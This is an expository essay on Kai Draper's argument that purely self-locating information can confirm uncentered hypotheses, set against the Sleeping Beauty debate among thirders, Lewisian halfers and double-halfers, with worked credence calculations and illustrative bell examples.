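# Kai Draper on whether self-locating evidence confirms uncentered hypotheses

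## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the question about evidence

Self-locating information is information about who, where or when one is: that today is Monday, say, or that this is the fourth floor. Philosophers contrast it with information about what the world is like, which they call uncentered. Kai Draper's paper "The Evidential Relevance of Self-Locating Information", which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2013, asks whether information of the self-locating kind can be evidence for or against an uncentered hypothesis. Can learning what day it is give someone a reason to be more confident, or less, that a coin landed heads? (The paper bears the name Kai Draper; the University of Delaware's page *Kaila Draper* gives the author's current name, and a professorship in philosophy there.)

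In daily life, self-locating information clearly seems to bear on what the world is like, but only because it usually arrives with information about the world. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, describes a passenger on a long flight who does not know when the plane will land. When she learns that it is now 6 p.m., she also learns a fact about the world, that the flight lands after 6 p.m., and she may well become more confident that the crew will serve dinner. Nobody disputes this. The dispute is about self-locating information that comes alone. Titelbaum's example is a woman at home in the dark with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. As the film runs, she learns only that time has passed. Intuitively, her opinions about what the world is like should not change, since only her position in time has changed.

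That thought generalizes to the irrelevance thesis, according to which self-locating information cannot be evidence for or against an uncentered hypothesis. Titelbaum thinks the thesis is false. His counterexample is the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a coin toss and a forgetful sleeper that philosophers have argued about since 2000.

### Centered and uncentered propositions

The standard example of a self-locating belief comes from the philosopher John Perry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with it. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Until then, he was like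 someone with a good map of the world that lacked the arrow marked "you are here".

David Lewis formalized the distinction in 1979. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a centered world is a possible world together with a particular individual and a time in it. Propositions, on this approach, are sets of centered worlds. A proposition is uncentered if, whenever it includes one centered world, it also includes every other centered world with the same possible world in it, so its truth in a given possible world doesn't depend on who you are or what time it is. Otherwise it is centered, or self-locating.

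In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes gives a simple test for whether a belief is self-locating. Two people who both believe that a Republican won the 1992 US presidential election are either both right or both wrong, but if two people both believe "it is Monday", one may be right and the other wrong. "The coin landed heads" is like the belief about the election, so it is not self-locating.

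### Credence, conditionalization and confirmation

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Their credence in no rain should be 0.2, because credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1.

Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing credences when evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps: drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiply all the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Suppose a friend rolls a die out of sight. Your credence in a six is 1/6. The friend truthfully tells you that the number is even, and you learn nothing more. One, three and five go to zero, the credence in each of the remaining three possibilities doubles,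 and your credence in a six becomes 1/3. In symbols, on learning E the new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

When two possibilities both fit the evidence, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, because the evidence gives no reason to favor one over the other.

Evidence E confirms H when P(H given E) is greater than P(H), disconfirms H when it is smaller, and is irrelevant to H when the two are equal. On a roll of a fair die, "the number is even" confirms "it is a six", because 1/3 is greater than 1/6. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, instead says that E confirms H if and only if E is more likely given H than given not-H. The two conditions are equivalent for any H whose credence lies strictly between 0 and 1. By Bayes' theorem, P(H given E) / P(H) equals P(E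 given H) / P(E), and P(E) is a weighted average of P(E given H) and P(E given not-H). So the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when P(E given H) is greater than P(E given not-H). Bradley's form is useful for Sleeping Beauty because it shows how strongly a piece of evidence favors heads, whatever credence one starts from.

Conditionalization runs into trouble with self-locating beliefs because it can never raise a credence of zero, so whatever one is certain of stays certain. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, illustrates the problem with a person watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00. If she only ever conditionalized, she would still be certain at 9:01 that it is 9:00.

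Bradley distinguishes this kind of change, in which someone must give up a belief because its truth value has changed, from a discovery, in which someone unsure of her location learns it from a watch or a map. He thinks ordinary confirmation theory handles discoveries well. Sleeping Beauty goes through both kinds of change, one after the other.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention. Robert Stalnaker, who had come across similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave it its name.

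Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. The wakings feel exactly alike. Beauty is perfectly rational and knows all of this in advance. When she wakes on Monday, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? In many later versions, the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, and the second question is what her credence in heads should be after that.

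On waking, Beauty can be in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

H1 is a different possible world from T1 and T2, which are the same world at different times and so differ only in self-location. A fourth combination, heads and Tuesday, is missing because Beauty sleeps through it.

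There are two intuitive answers. One is that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew on Sunday that she would wake up. The other is that it should be 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so about one waking in three would follow heads.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

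Elga defends 1/3 without counting wakings. Write P for the credences Beauty should have when she first wakes.

Suppose first that Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. She would then know that she is in T1 or T2. The two feel the same from the inside, and the same uncentered propositions are true in both, so Elga holds that even a very restricted principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. Her credence in T1 after learning "tails" is P(T1 given T1 or T2), and her credence in T2 is P(T2 given T1 or T2). These are equal, so P(T1) = P(T2).

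The researchers could toss the coin before waking Beauty, or wake her on Monday and toss it afterwards, since the result only affects what happens on Tuesday. Elga holds that her credence on waking should be the same either way, so he supposes that they toss late and that she knows it. If she then learns that it is Monday, she knows that she is in H1 or T1. Her credence in H1 is now her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. So P(H1 given H1 or T1) = 1/2, which means that P(H1) = P(T1).

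All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. Heads is true only in H1, so Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1/3. When she learns that it is Monday, it returns to (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday morning because her own location in time has become relevant to the toss. He does not say she has gained new information, because he reserves that term for evidence that rules out possible worlds, and waking leaves both the heads world and the tails world open. If on Sunday she had been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, her credence in heads would have been 1/2 on either supposition. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her overall credence is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3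 × 0 = 1/3. Titelbaum, who also answers 1/3, uses the word "learn" more broadly and describes the same drop as Beauty's response to purely self-locating information.

This answer has an odd consequence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, yet she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3, even though she will have gained no new information in Elga's sense and suffered no lapse of reason. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, on which a person who foresees such a future credence ought to adopt it now. Elga takes the case as a counterexample to the principle.

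### Lewis's answer, and the double-halfer's

In his 2001 reply, David Lewis agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, but disagreed about which credence to hold fixed at 1/2.

Lewis starts from the principle that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. According to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, she learns on waking that she has a waking today, which rules out only the combination of heads and Tuesday. Lewis denies that this bears on the toss. So her credence in heads stays at 1/2, all of it on H1 (heads and Monday), and the remaining 1/2 divides evenly between T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday), giving P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4.

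Then the researchers tell her that it is Monday, and Lewis has her conditionalize. Her credence in T2 goes to zero, leaving H1 with 1/2 and T1 with 1/4. These sum to 3/4, so rescaling gives heads a credence of (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Many philosophers find that number hard to accept. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty now has a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin nobody has yet tossed will land heads. But this credence follows directly from conditionalization if her credence in heads on waking is 1/2 and she takes seriously the chance that it is Tuesday.

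Double-halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, because neither step rules out a possible world. On waking, they can agree with Lewis in assigning 1/2 to heads and Monday (H1), 1/4 to tails and Monday (T1), and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday (T2). Learning that it is Monday rules out T2. Double-halfers then move all of its 1/4 to T1, the other location in the tails world, and leave H1 at 1/2.

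If Beauty conditionalizes on "it is Monday", her new credence in heads is P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)). This equals 1/2 only if P(H1) and P(T1) are equal. If P(H1) is 1/2, then P(T1) must also be 1/2, so P(T2) is 0 and Beauty wakes up certain that it is Monday. Therefore, if she thinks it might be Tuesday, she cannot have credence 1/2 in heads both on waking and after conditionalizing on "it is Monday". Elga rejects the 1/2 on waking, Lewis rejects the 1/2 after she learns the day, and the double-halfer rejects conditionalizing on the day.

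| Position | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday | When self-locating information moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 | On waking, and again on learning the day |
| Lewisian halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | Only on learning the day |
| Double-halfer (Meacham) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Never |

Ackermans classifies most of the published positions as thirder. Builes lists Draper as a thirder, citing a 2008 paper Draper wrote with Joel Pust. Ackermans classifies Bradley as a Lewisian halfer and Pust, based on a 2012 paper, as a double-halfer.

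Lewis, in the middle row of the table, is a halfer who accepts some self-locating information as evidence about the coin. He thinks Beauty's waking gives her no evidence about how it landed, but he counts "it is Monday", which is also self-locating, as evidence for heads. It is certain to be Monday if the coin landed heads and only 1/2 likely if it landed tails, so by Bradley's test the news confirms heads. Elga assigns the same two probabilities. For both of them the news doubles the odds on heads, from 1:2 to 1:1 for Elga and from 1:1 to 2:1 for Lewis. They disagree about Beauty's initial odds, but both reject the irrelevance thesis, unlike the double-halfer.

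## Draper's argument that self-locating evidence can be relevant

Draper's 2013 paper tries to refute the irrelevance thesis without first solving Sleeping Beauty. According to the abstract, several attractive views about confirmation and probabilistic reasoning seem to be wrong if the answer to the puzzle is 1/3, and some writers have used the puzzle to argue against them. Titelbaum is one of these writers. Draper argues against two of these views on other grounds.

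One is the irrelevance thesis. The other is the conditionalization thesis, which she calls a basic tenet of Bayesian confirmation theory: an ideally rational agent who gets new information changes her credence in an uncentered hypothesis only by conditionalization.

Draper argues against both theses with two counterexamples that are "much less puzzling than Sleeping Beauty." This account rests on the paper's abstract, where Draper does not describe the cases or say whether each one targets one thesis or both. The abstract also contains no answer to Sleeping Beauty, only what seems to follow if the answer is 1/3, although Draper had argued for that answer with Joel Pust in 2008.

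### Why a simpler case would help

If Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, the irrelevance thesis is false, because waking rules out neither outcome of the toss. The conditionalization thesis is also false, because she cannot reach 1/3 by conditionalizing her Sunday credences on what she learns. All she learns about the world is that she wakes at least once. She was already certain of that on Sunday, and conditionalizing on a certainty changes nothing (if P(E) = 1, then P(H given E) = P(H)). She also learns that she is now in one of the experiment's wakings. But on Sunday she was certain that it was Sunday, so her credence that she was in one of those wakings was zero, and conditionalizing on it would mean dividing by zero.

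But this argument works equally well in reverse. Someone who finds the two theses more plausible than the answer 1/3 can conclude that 1/3 is wrong. Lewis reasoned roughly this way when he argued that Beauty's credence should stay at 1/2 because waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. A case in which nearly everyone agrees about what the agent should believe would settle the dispute.

A case against one thesis may leave the other standing. Lewis, for one, rejects the irrelevance thesis and keeps conditionalization.

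A defender of the conditionalization thesis can also grant that conditionalization handles self-locating beliefs badly, as it does in Meacham's example of the person watching a clock. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, calls the rule "clearly inadequate" for credences in self-locating propositions. He and Meacham proposed the same replacement for it in papers published between 2010 and 2015, though he doubts that they have convinced anyone. But the thesis only covers opinions about what the world is like, and the time on a clock is not an uncentered hypothesis. To refute the thesis, Draper needs a case in which an agent rightly changes her credence in something like "the coin landed heads" by some means other than conditionalization.

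### A bell that rings on one day or on two

The following example is not Draper's, but it shows how a simple case can tell against the irrelevance thesis.

On Sunday, researchers toss a fair coin and do not tell you how it landed. You will be awake on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Monday night a drug will erase your memory of the day. The two days look and feel alike. If the coin landed heads, a bell rings at noon on both days. If it landed tails, the bell rings at noon on Monday only. You know all this in advance, so you are certain you will hear the bell at least once.

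You wake up and wait for noon. These are your credences that morning, with what will happen at noon in each case:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/4 (bell) | 1/4 (bell) |
| Tails | 1/4 (bell) | 1/4 (silence) |

These numbers are much less controversial than the ones in Sleeping Beauty. You spend two days awake whether the coin lands heads or tails, so being awake does not favor either outcome. Thirders and halfers can therefore agree that your credence in heads should be 1/2. Within each row, you have no reason to think one day is more likely than the other.

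Then the bell rings. That rules out the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday, and leaves three possibilities, each with credence 1/4. Conditionalizing rescales these credences to 1/3 each. Two of the three are heads possibilities, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

When the bell rings, you learn that it is ringing now. You already knew that it rings at some point in the experiment, so you learn nothing new about the world, whereas Titelbaum's airline passenger also learned a new fact about the world. The heads world and the tails world are both still possible. If 2/3 is the right credence, then purely self-locating information has confirmed an uncentered hypothesis.

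The even split between Monday and Tuesday is not essential. Let p be your credence that it is Monday, given that the coin landed tails. If the coin landed heads, the bell is certain to ring today. If it landed tails, the bell rings today only if today is Monday, which has probability p. So:

P(heads given bell) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × p) = 1/(1 + p).

With p = 1/2 this is 2/3. It equals 1/2 only when p = 1, meaning you are certain that it is Monday if the coin landed tails. So anyone who gives Tuesday some chance, and who conditionalizes, must become more confident of heads. Unlike Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty, which relied on a principle of indifference, the claim that the bell is relevant needs only some uncertainty about the day.

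The effect is larger in a longer experiment. Suppose it lasts a hundred days, with the drug every night, and the bell rings every day after heads but only on the first day after tails. If you think each day equally likely, p is 1/100, and hearing the bell raises your credence in heads to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

### What a defender of irrelevance rejects

A defender of the irrelevance thesis can accept all four of the credences you had that morning, but rejects conditionalizing on "the bell is ringing now" and letting the result change your credence in heads. The defender relies on the principle that information that rules out no possible world should not shift credence from one world to another, which Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. On this view, you should update as double-halfers do in Sleeping Beauty, moving the 1/4 on tails and Tuesday to tails and Monday. You then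 have credence 1/4 in each of the two heads possibilities and 1/2 in tails and Monday, so your credence in heads is still 1/2.

These credences are coherent, but they fit poorly with what you should think if noon passes in silence. Silence happens only on Tuesday after tails, so it would take your credence in heads to zero. The defender agrees, because silence rules out a world. In the morning, then, you have a 1/4 chance of hearing nothing and dropping to zero, and a 3/4 chance of hearing the bell and staying at 1/2. Your expected credence in heads after noon is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, although your credence now is 1/2. The test could lower your credence in heads but never raise it. Conditionalization avoids this by raising your credence to 2/3 when you hear the bell, which makes your expected credence 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

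A similar case has nothing to do with self-location. Alice and Bob are randomly assigned to separate rooms, and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a bell rings in both rooms, and if it lands tails, the bell rings only in the first. Alice knows who she is but not which room she is in. She has four possibilities at 1/4 each, just as you did, and when she hears the bell, her credence in heads should be 2/3. Nobody who accepts conditionalization disputes this, because Alice has learned a fact about the world, that the bell rang in Alice's room. This was not certain in advance, and it rules out the world in which the coin landed tails and Alice is in the second room.

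In Alice's case the four possibilities are four different worlds, and in yours they are two worlds at two times each. The defender has to explain why this difference should matter so much when the probabilities are identical. They can point out that Alice might never have heard a bell, whereas you were bound to hear one on some day. On Sunday you could predict that, however the coin landed, you would at some point hear the bell and, if you conditionalized, become 2/3 confident of heads. It seems odd that an experience you were certain to have should change your confidence. Elga's answer to Sleeping Beauty has the same odd feature.

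The prediction is correct, but it leaves out the silent days. If the coin landed tails in the hundred-day experiment, conditionalizing is sure to mislead you on one day, when you hear the bell and become about 99 percent confident of heads. On the other ninety-nine days, you hear no bell and are correctly certain of tails from noon on. When you do hear the bell, you have no special reason to think that today is the one day when the evidence is misleading. Keeping your credence in heads at 1/2 then seems much harder to defend than the halfer's 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, where Beauty never observes a silent day.

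### Evidence without a prior probability

The example of the bell at noon is consistent with the conditionalization thesis. That morning you had a credence of 3/4 that the bell would ring today, and 1/2 that it would ring today and the coin had landed heads. Your new credence in heads is the second number divided by the first, which is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. To conditionalize on evidence in the usual way, an agent must already have had some credence in it, and that credence must be greater than zero because it is the divisor.

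Three years earlier, in "Evidence without Priors" (*Philo* 13(1), pages 18–22), Draper had argued that a person can acquire evidence that had no probability, "not even zero", before she acquired it. If so, a rational agent can change her credence in a hypothesis by means other than conditionalization. Draper thinks that certain analyses of Sleeping Beauty already lead to this conclusion, but because those analyses are controversial, she alters the story to produce what she considers an obvious example. The abstract does not describe the altered story.

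The phrase "not even zero" matters because a credence of zero is still an opinion. Someone certain that a coin has two tails gives zero credence to its landing heads, whereas someone who has never heard of okapis has no credence at all that they eat leaves.

A small change to the bell example, again not Draper's, shows how self-locating evidence might lack a prior probability. Suppose that the bell rings on the same days as before but is already ringing when you wake up, and that on the silent day you wake to silence. Your evidence is that a bell is ringing today. On Sunday, you were certain that a bell would ring on Monday and had a credence of 1/2 that one would ring on Tuesday. But now you don't know whether today is Monday or Tuesday, so neither number is your earlier credence in what you have just learned.

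The answer depends on the content of a self-locating belief. If its content is a set of centered worlds, as Lewis proposed, then on Sunday you could already consider the proposition that a bell is ringing and it is Monday or Tuesday. You gave it a credence of zero because you were certain that it was Sunday. But perhaps the thought you have on waking is about one particular day, picked out simply as "today", and nobody can have that thought before the day arrives. In that case, you had no earlier credence in it.

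Either way, you cannot reach a new credence in heads by conditionalizing your Sunday credences on this evidence. Yet it seems implausible that your credence should depend on whether the bell starts ringing at noon or before you wake up. If you should have a credence of 2/3 in heads when it starts at noon, you should surely have the same credence when you wake to it. Your credence in heads then rises from 1/2 on Sunday to 2/3 on waking, without your conditionalizing on anything you learned. So if 2/3 is correct here, both theses that Draper attacks are false.

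This argument depends on the claim that some evidence has no usable prior and on the claim that such evidence is relevant to the hypothesis. A defender of the irrelevance thesis will deny the second claim, say that your credence in heads should be 1/2 whenever the bell starts, and conclude that there is no change in credence for conditionalization to explain.

Someone who accepts the 2/3 can still try to save conditionalization by applying it to credences you never had. Before taking account of the bell, you would have given 1/4 to each of the four possibilities, and conditionalizing those credences on the bell gives 2/3. Sarah Moss defends a similar two-step procedure in "Updating as Communication" (2012). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the agent first uses what she recalls from her earlier self to form a hypothetical set of credences, then changes those to reflect what she has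 genuinely learned. This keeps the arithmetic of conditionalization but gives up part of the thesis, which was about how an agent's opinions change over time, because you never held the four credences of 1/4.

Another reply, which does not rely on hypothetical credences, is that a person can have a conditional credence without having any credence in the condition. You may have no opinion about whether your neighbor will toss a coin tonight and still have a credence of 1/2 that it will land heads if she tosses it. So the absence of P(E) does not by itself show that there is no P(H given E). The reply works only if the agent could think about the evidence beforehand, as you can think about your neighbor's coin. If "a bell is ringing today" expresses a thought you could not have had on Sunday, you had no credence conditional on it on Sunday.

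The hypothetical credences are easy to imagine in the bell case, since you could have been awake and not yet listening. They are harder to imagine for Beauty's evidence that she is awake. Pust (2013), in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge*, defends the objection that her credence in being awake now can only be 1, so she has no lower credence from which to update.

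## The view that self-locating evidence is irrelevant, and objections to it

Philosophers seem to have written little in direct reply to Draper's 2013 paper. PhilArchive's index lists only two works that cite it. Meacham, Pust and Bradley had published their main work on the question before it appeared. Among later critiques of the irrelevance thesis, Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) cites Draper's 2008 paper with Pust but not the 2013 one, and Ackermans's *A double-halfer embarrassment* (2025) cites neither. The best case for the thesis therefore comes from philosophers who were arguing mainly against Elga and Lewis.

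### Meacham's rule and the Halfer Rule

In an early draft of his 2008 paper, Meacham explicitly stated the irrelevance thesis, the claim that changes in purely self-locating beliefs should not affect beliefs about what the world is like. He credits Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle with essentially the same account, published in 1993.

Meacham's rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, starts from hypothetical priors, the credences a person ought to have with no evidence at all. A person following the rule first sets to zero their credence in every centered world that the evidence rules out. They then rescale their credences in the surviving possible worlds to sum to 1, keeping the ratios between the worlds' priors. Finally, they divide each world's credence among the locations left in it, in proportion to the locations' priors. Conitzer discusses a rule that the philosopher R. A. Briggs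 named the Halfer Rule, under which a person discards the possible worlds that the evidence rules out and keeps the proportions among the rest. This rule covers only possible worlds and leaves open how to divide credence within each one.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B, with two locations in each, and you give each location a credence of 1/4. Evidence then rules out one of the locations in A. If you rescale your credences location by location, which Meacham calls centered conditionalization, the three remaining locations get 1/3 each, so your credence in A falls to 1/3. On Meacham's rule, your credence in A stays at 1/2 because A is still possible.

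Meacham's main argument for his rule is about the passage of time. In his clock example, the person watching gives A and B equal credence at 9:00. At 9:01 she has two new locations to consider, A at 9:01 and B at 9:01. Centered conditionalization sets her credences by the priors of these new locations, which it doesn't tie to the priors of the old ones. Her credence in A could therefore jump to any value just because a minute had passed. On Meacham's rule, her credence in A depends on the prior of A as a whole, which doesn't change. Someone who prefers centered conditionalization can add a principle linking each location to its successor, but Meacham considers needing this extra principle a disadvantage.

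He also has an argument about brains in vats, which Ackermans (2024) summarizes in *Sleeping Beauty*. Suppose you give some small credence to the hypothesis that a machine is making brains whose experiences exactly match yours, and keeps making more. If you give each new brain its own share of credence, the hypothesis becomes more probable with every brain. Suppose the odds on it are 1 to 99 when its world contains one place where you might be. When there are 9,900 such places, the odds are 9,900 to 99, or 100 to 1, even though you have observed only the passage of time.

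This is a good reason not to raise your credence in a world merely because it has gained locations, which Elga does when Beauty wakes, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that removes locations. Lewis doesn't change his credence in a world when it gains locations and lowers it when it loses them, so the brains don't pose a problem for his account. Meacham concedes that his own account also has counterintuitive consequences, but he thinks they are less bad than those of Elga's account and no worse than those of Lewis's.

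### Pust's argument that the evidence has no prior

Pust supports double-halfing in a different way. In "Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence" (2012), he argues that nobody can have a prior credence in a temporally indexical claim, one that essentially involves "now" or "today".

Ackermans reconstructs the argument as starting from the traditional idea that a proposition's truth value does not change over time. "It is raining now" may be true when thought at 12:00 and false when thought at 12:05, so it must express a different proposition at each time. Pust holds that a person can entertain each proposition only at the time it is about. So at 12:00 you had no credence in what you learn at 12:05, and no credence in anything else conditional on it. Pust gives parallel arguments for two other accounts of indexical belief.

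If this is right, it blocks both Elga's argument and Lewis's. Elga works back to 1/3 from what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she learns that it is Monday, and Lewis reaches 2/3 by having her conditionalize on the same information. If she cannot conditionalize on it, neither has shown that her credence in heads should change from 1/2. Pust thinks this supports the double-halfer view and saves conditionalization from apparent counterexamples.

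In the *Philo* article, Draper, like Pust, starts from evidence without a prior, but concludes that a rational agent can change a credence by means other than conditionalization. Draper and Pust are partly discussing different claims. If conditionalization is only a rule for evidence that had a prior, evidence without one cannot be a counterexample to it. But the thesis Draper attacks is that conditionalization is the only rational way to change a credence in an uncentered hypothesis. That thesis is false if even one piece of evidence without a prior ought to change such a credence. Pust therefore needs a further premise, that the evidence should leave the agent's credence in heads unchanged. The lack of a prior does not establish this premise, because it shows only that conditionalization does not apply.

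Ackermans rejects the claim that a person can entertain an indexical proposition at only one moment. "Today" can refer to a whole day, so "today is Monday" can express the same proposition at 12:00 and at 12:05. He also argues that you can still update even if Pust is right about this. Suppose you have lost track of the day and the grocery store closes only on Mondays. Your credence that it is open today is 6/7. Five minutes later, you learn that it is Monday or Tuesday, and your credence should clearly drop to 1/2. Anyone who thinks the propositions change from minute to minute needs a principle for carrying credences from one proposition to the next, and that principle also lets you update on what day it is. In *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, Horgan (2015) defends a thirder's alternative, a broader form of conditionalization that can use possibilities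 that were not prior possibilities.

*A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation*, by Pust, has since raised a more general problem. We test whether evidence E confirms a hypothesis H by comparing how confident someone should be in H given her background knowledge with how confident she should be given that knowledge plus E. But an ideally rational agent plausibly knows her own current credences. Before she learns E, she is certain that she is unsure of it, and she loses that certainty when she learns E. Her new knowledge is therefore never just her old knowledge plus E. This problem affects all evidence, including the result of a die roll, so it gives no special reason to consider self-locating evidence irrelevant.

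### Builes and Adlam

Builes argues for the irrelevance thesis from time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for you at a time depends only on your state at that time. As Hedden puts it in *Time-Slice Rationality*, your relation to yourself at another time is not importantly different, for judging rationality, from your relation to another person. Time-slice rationality conflicts with conditionalization, which requires you to fit today's credences to yesterday's. Builes claims that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should also accept that essentially indexical information is never evidence about non-indexical matters. Pust and Builes defend much the same conclusion, although Pust wants to save conditionalization and Builes starts from a view that conflicts with it.

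Meacham's clock suggests one reason the two ideas fit together. Centered conditionalization needs an extra principle to keep credences steady, and the natural one links successive moments in the same person's life. Someone who thinks such links have no special importance for rationality will find that principle hard to justify. Meacham's rule mostly doesn't need it. But both rules calculate credences from hypothetical priors and present evidence, so time-slice rationality doesn't rule out centered conditionalization without a further argument about the priors.

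In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) starts from doubts about self-locating credences themselves. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, the possible answers belong to different possible worlds, since in any one world you woke at only one time. Your credences can reflect the biological process that woke you. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates are in the same world. Her example, from Elga, is a man who believes he is Dr Evil and then learns that Dr Evil has an exact duplicate. No physical process placed him in one body rather than the other, so there is none for his credence to reflect.

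Adlam concludes that no way of dividing credence within a world is rationally compelling. She thinks betting does not settle the matter, because the best bets depend on the bettor's goals. For example, a policy that lets 90 percent of a group win their bets suits someone who wants as many winners as possible. She allows that there may be a compelling way to distribute credence among worlds, but once that is fixed, you may divide each world's share however you like. She says in a footnote that this implies double-halfing is the correct response to Sleeping Beauty, but does not discuss the puzzle further.

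Being free to divide your credence in a world among its locations as you like does not make self-locating evidence irrelevant. For someone who conditionalizes, the bell favors heads however she divides her credence in tails between the two days, provided that Tuesday gets some of it. The irrelevance thesis depends instead on the instruction to settle credences in worlds first and leave them unchanged when evidence rules out a location, and that instruction is what is in dispute.

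### Bradley's narrower thesis

In *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, Bradley (2007) defends only part of the irrelevance thesis. He describes a rollercoaster rider who can see the top of the loop and is certain she will reach it. When she gets there, she comes to believe "I am at the top", but this settles nothing she was unsure about, so her opinions about what the world is like should not change. His version of the Relevance-Limiting Thesis covers only cases like this, in which someone gains or loses self-locating beliefs that she was not uncertain about. If someone does not know where she is and then finds out, she should conditionalize, and her credences in uncentered hypotheses may change.

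This version therefore allows the bell to confirm heads, since you spend the morning unsure whether it is Monday. In Sleeping Beauty, it can be used to defend a credence of 1/2 in heads when Beauty wakes, but not after she learns the day.

Bradley argues that Beauty should assign 1/2 to heads when she wakes, and he appeals to selection effects, the ways in which a method of gathering evidence limits what the evidence can show. In an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, you catch some fish with a net that cannot hold any shorter than six inches. All the fish you catch are longer than that, but this doesn't confirm that every fish in the lake is. Similarly, Beauty can only observe a day on which she is awake. There is at least one such day whether the coin lands heads or tails, so finding herself awake has probability 1 either way and confirms neither.

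The argument depends on whether the net is the right model. Bradley grants that the selection procedure is only a metaphor when the evidence is self-locating. If today were instead picked at random from Monday and Tuesday, Beauty would have a 1/2 chance of being awake after heads and would be certain to be awake after tails. Her credence in heads would then be (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. Ackermans objects that Beauty's evidence is that the researchers wake her today, not merely on some day.

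Bradley also objects to Meacham's rule. Suppose a universe contains either one person or two, each alone in a numbered cubicle, and you learn that you are person 1. The probability of this was 1 if there is one person and 1/2 if there are two, assuming you were equally likely to be either. If you began with equal credence in the two hypotheses, your credence that there is only one person should rise to 2/3. Meacham's rule leaves it at 1/2, which Bradley finds implausible. A referee replied that this might count in Meacham's favor, since the example is a small version of the Doomsday Argument, which most philosophers want to resist. That argument infers from a person's place in the order of births that relatively few people will ever live. Bradley answers that none of the argument's many critics had suggested resisting it in Meacham's way.

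### Two tests with a second coin

Titelbaum's "An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers" (2012) adds a coin to Sleeping Beauty. The researchers toss one fair coin on Monday, which decides whether Beauty wakes on Tuesday, and another on Tuesday, which affects nothing. When she wakes, what should her credence be that today's coin lands heads? For a halfer, Ackermans shows, there are three cases:

| How the coins land | Halfer's credence | Credence that today's coin lands heads, in that case |
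|---|---|---|
| Monday heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| Monday tails, Tuesday heads | 1/4 | 1/2, if Monday and Tuesday are equally likely |
| Monday tails, Tuesday tails | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. An uneven split between the days changes the total, but it still exceeds 1/2 unless Beauty is certain in the second case that it is Monday. A thirder gets 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin to toss herself, and it seems absurd for her to expect heads.

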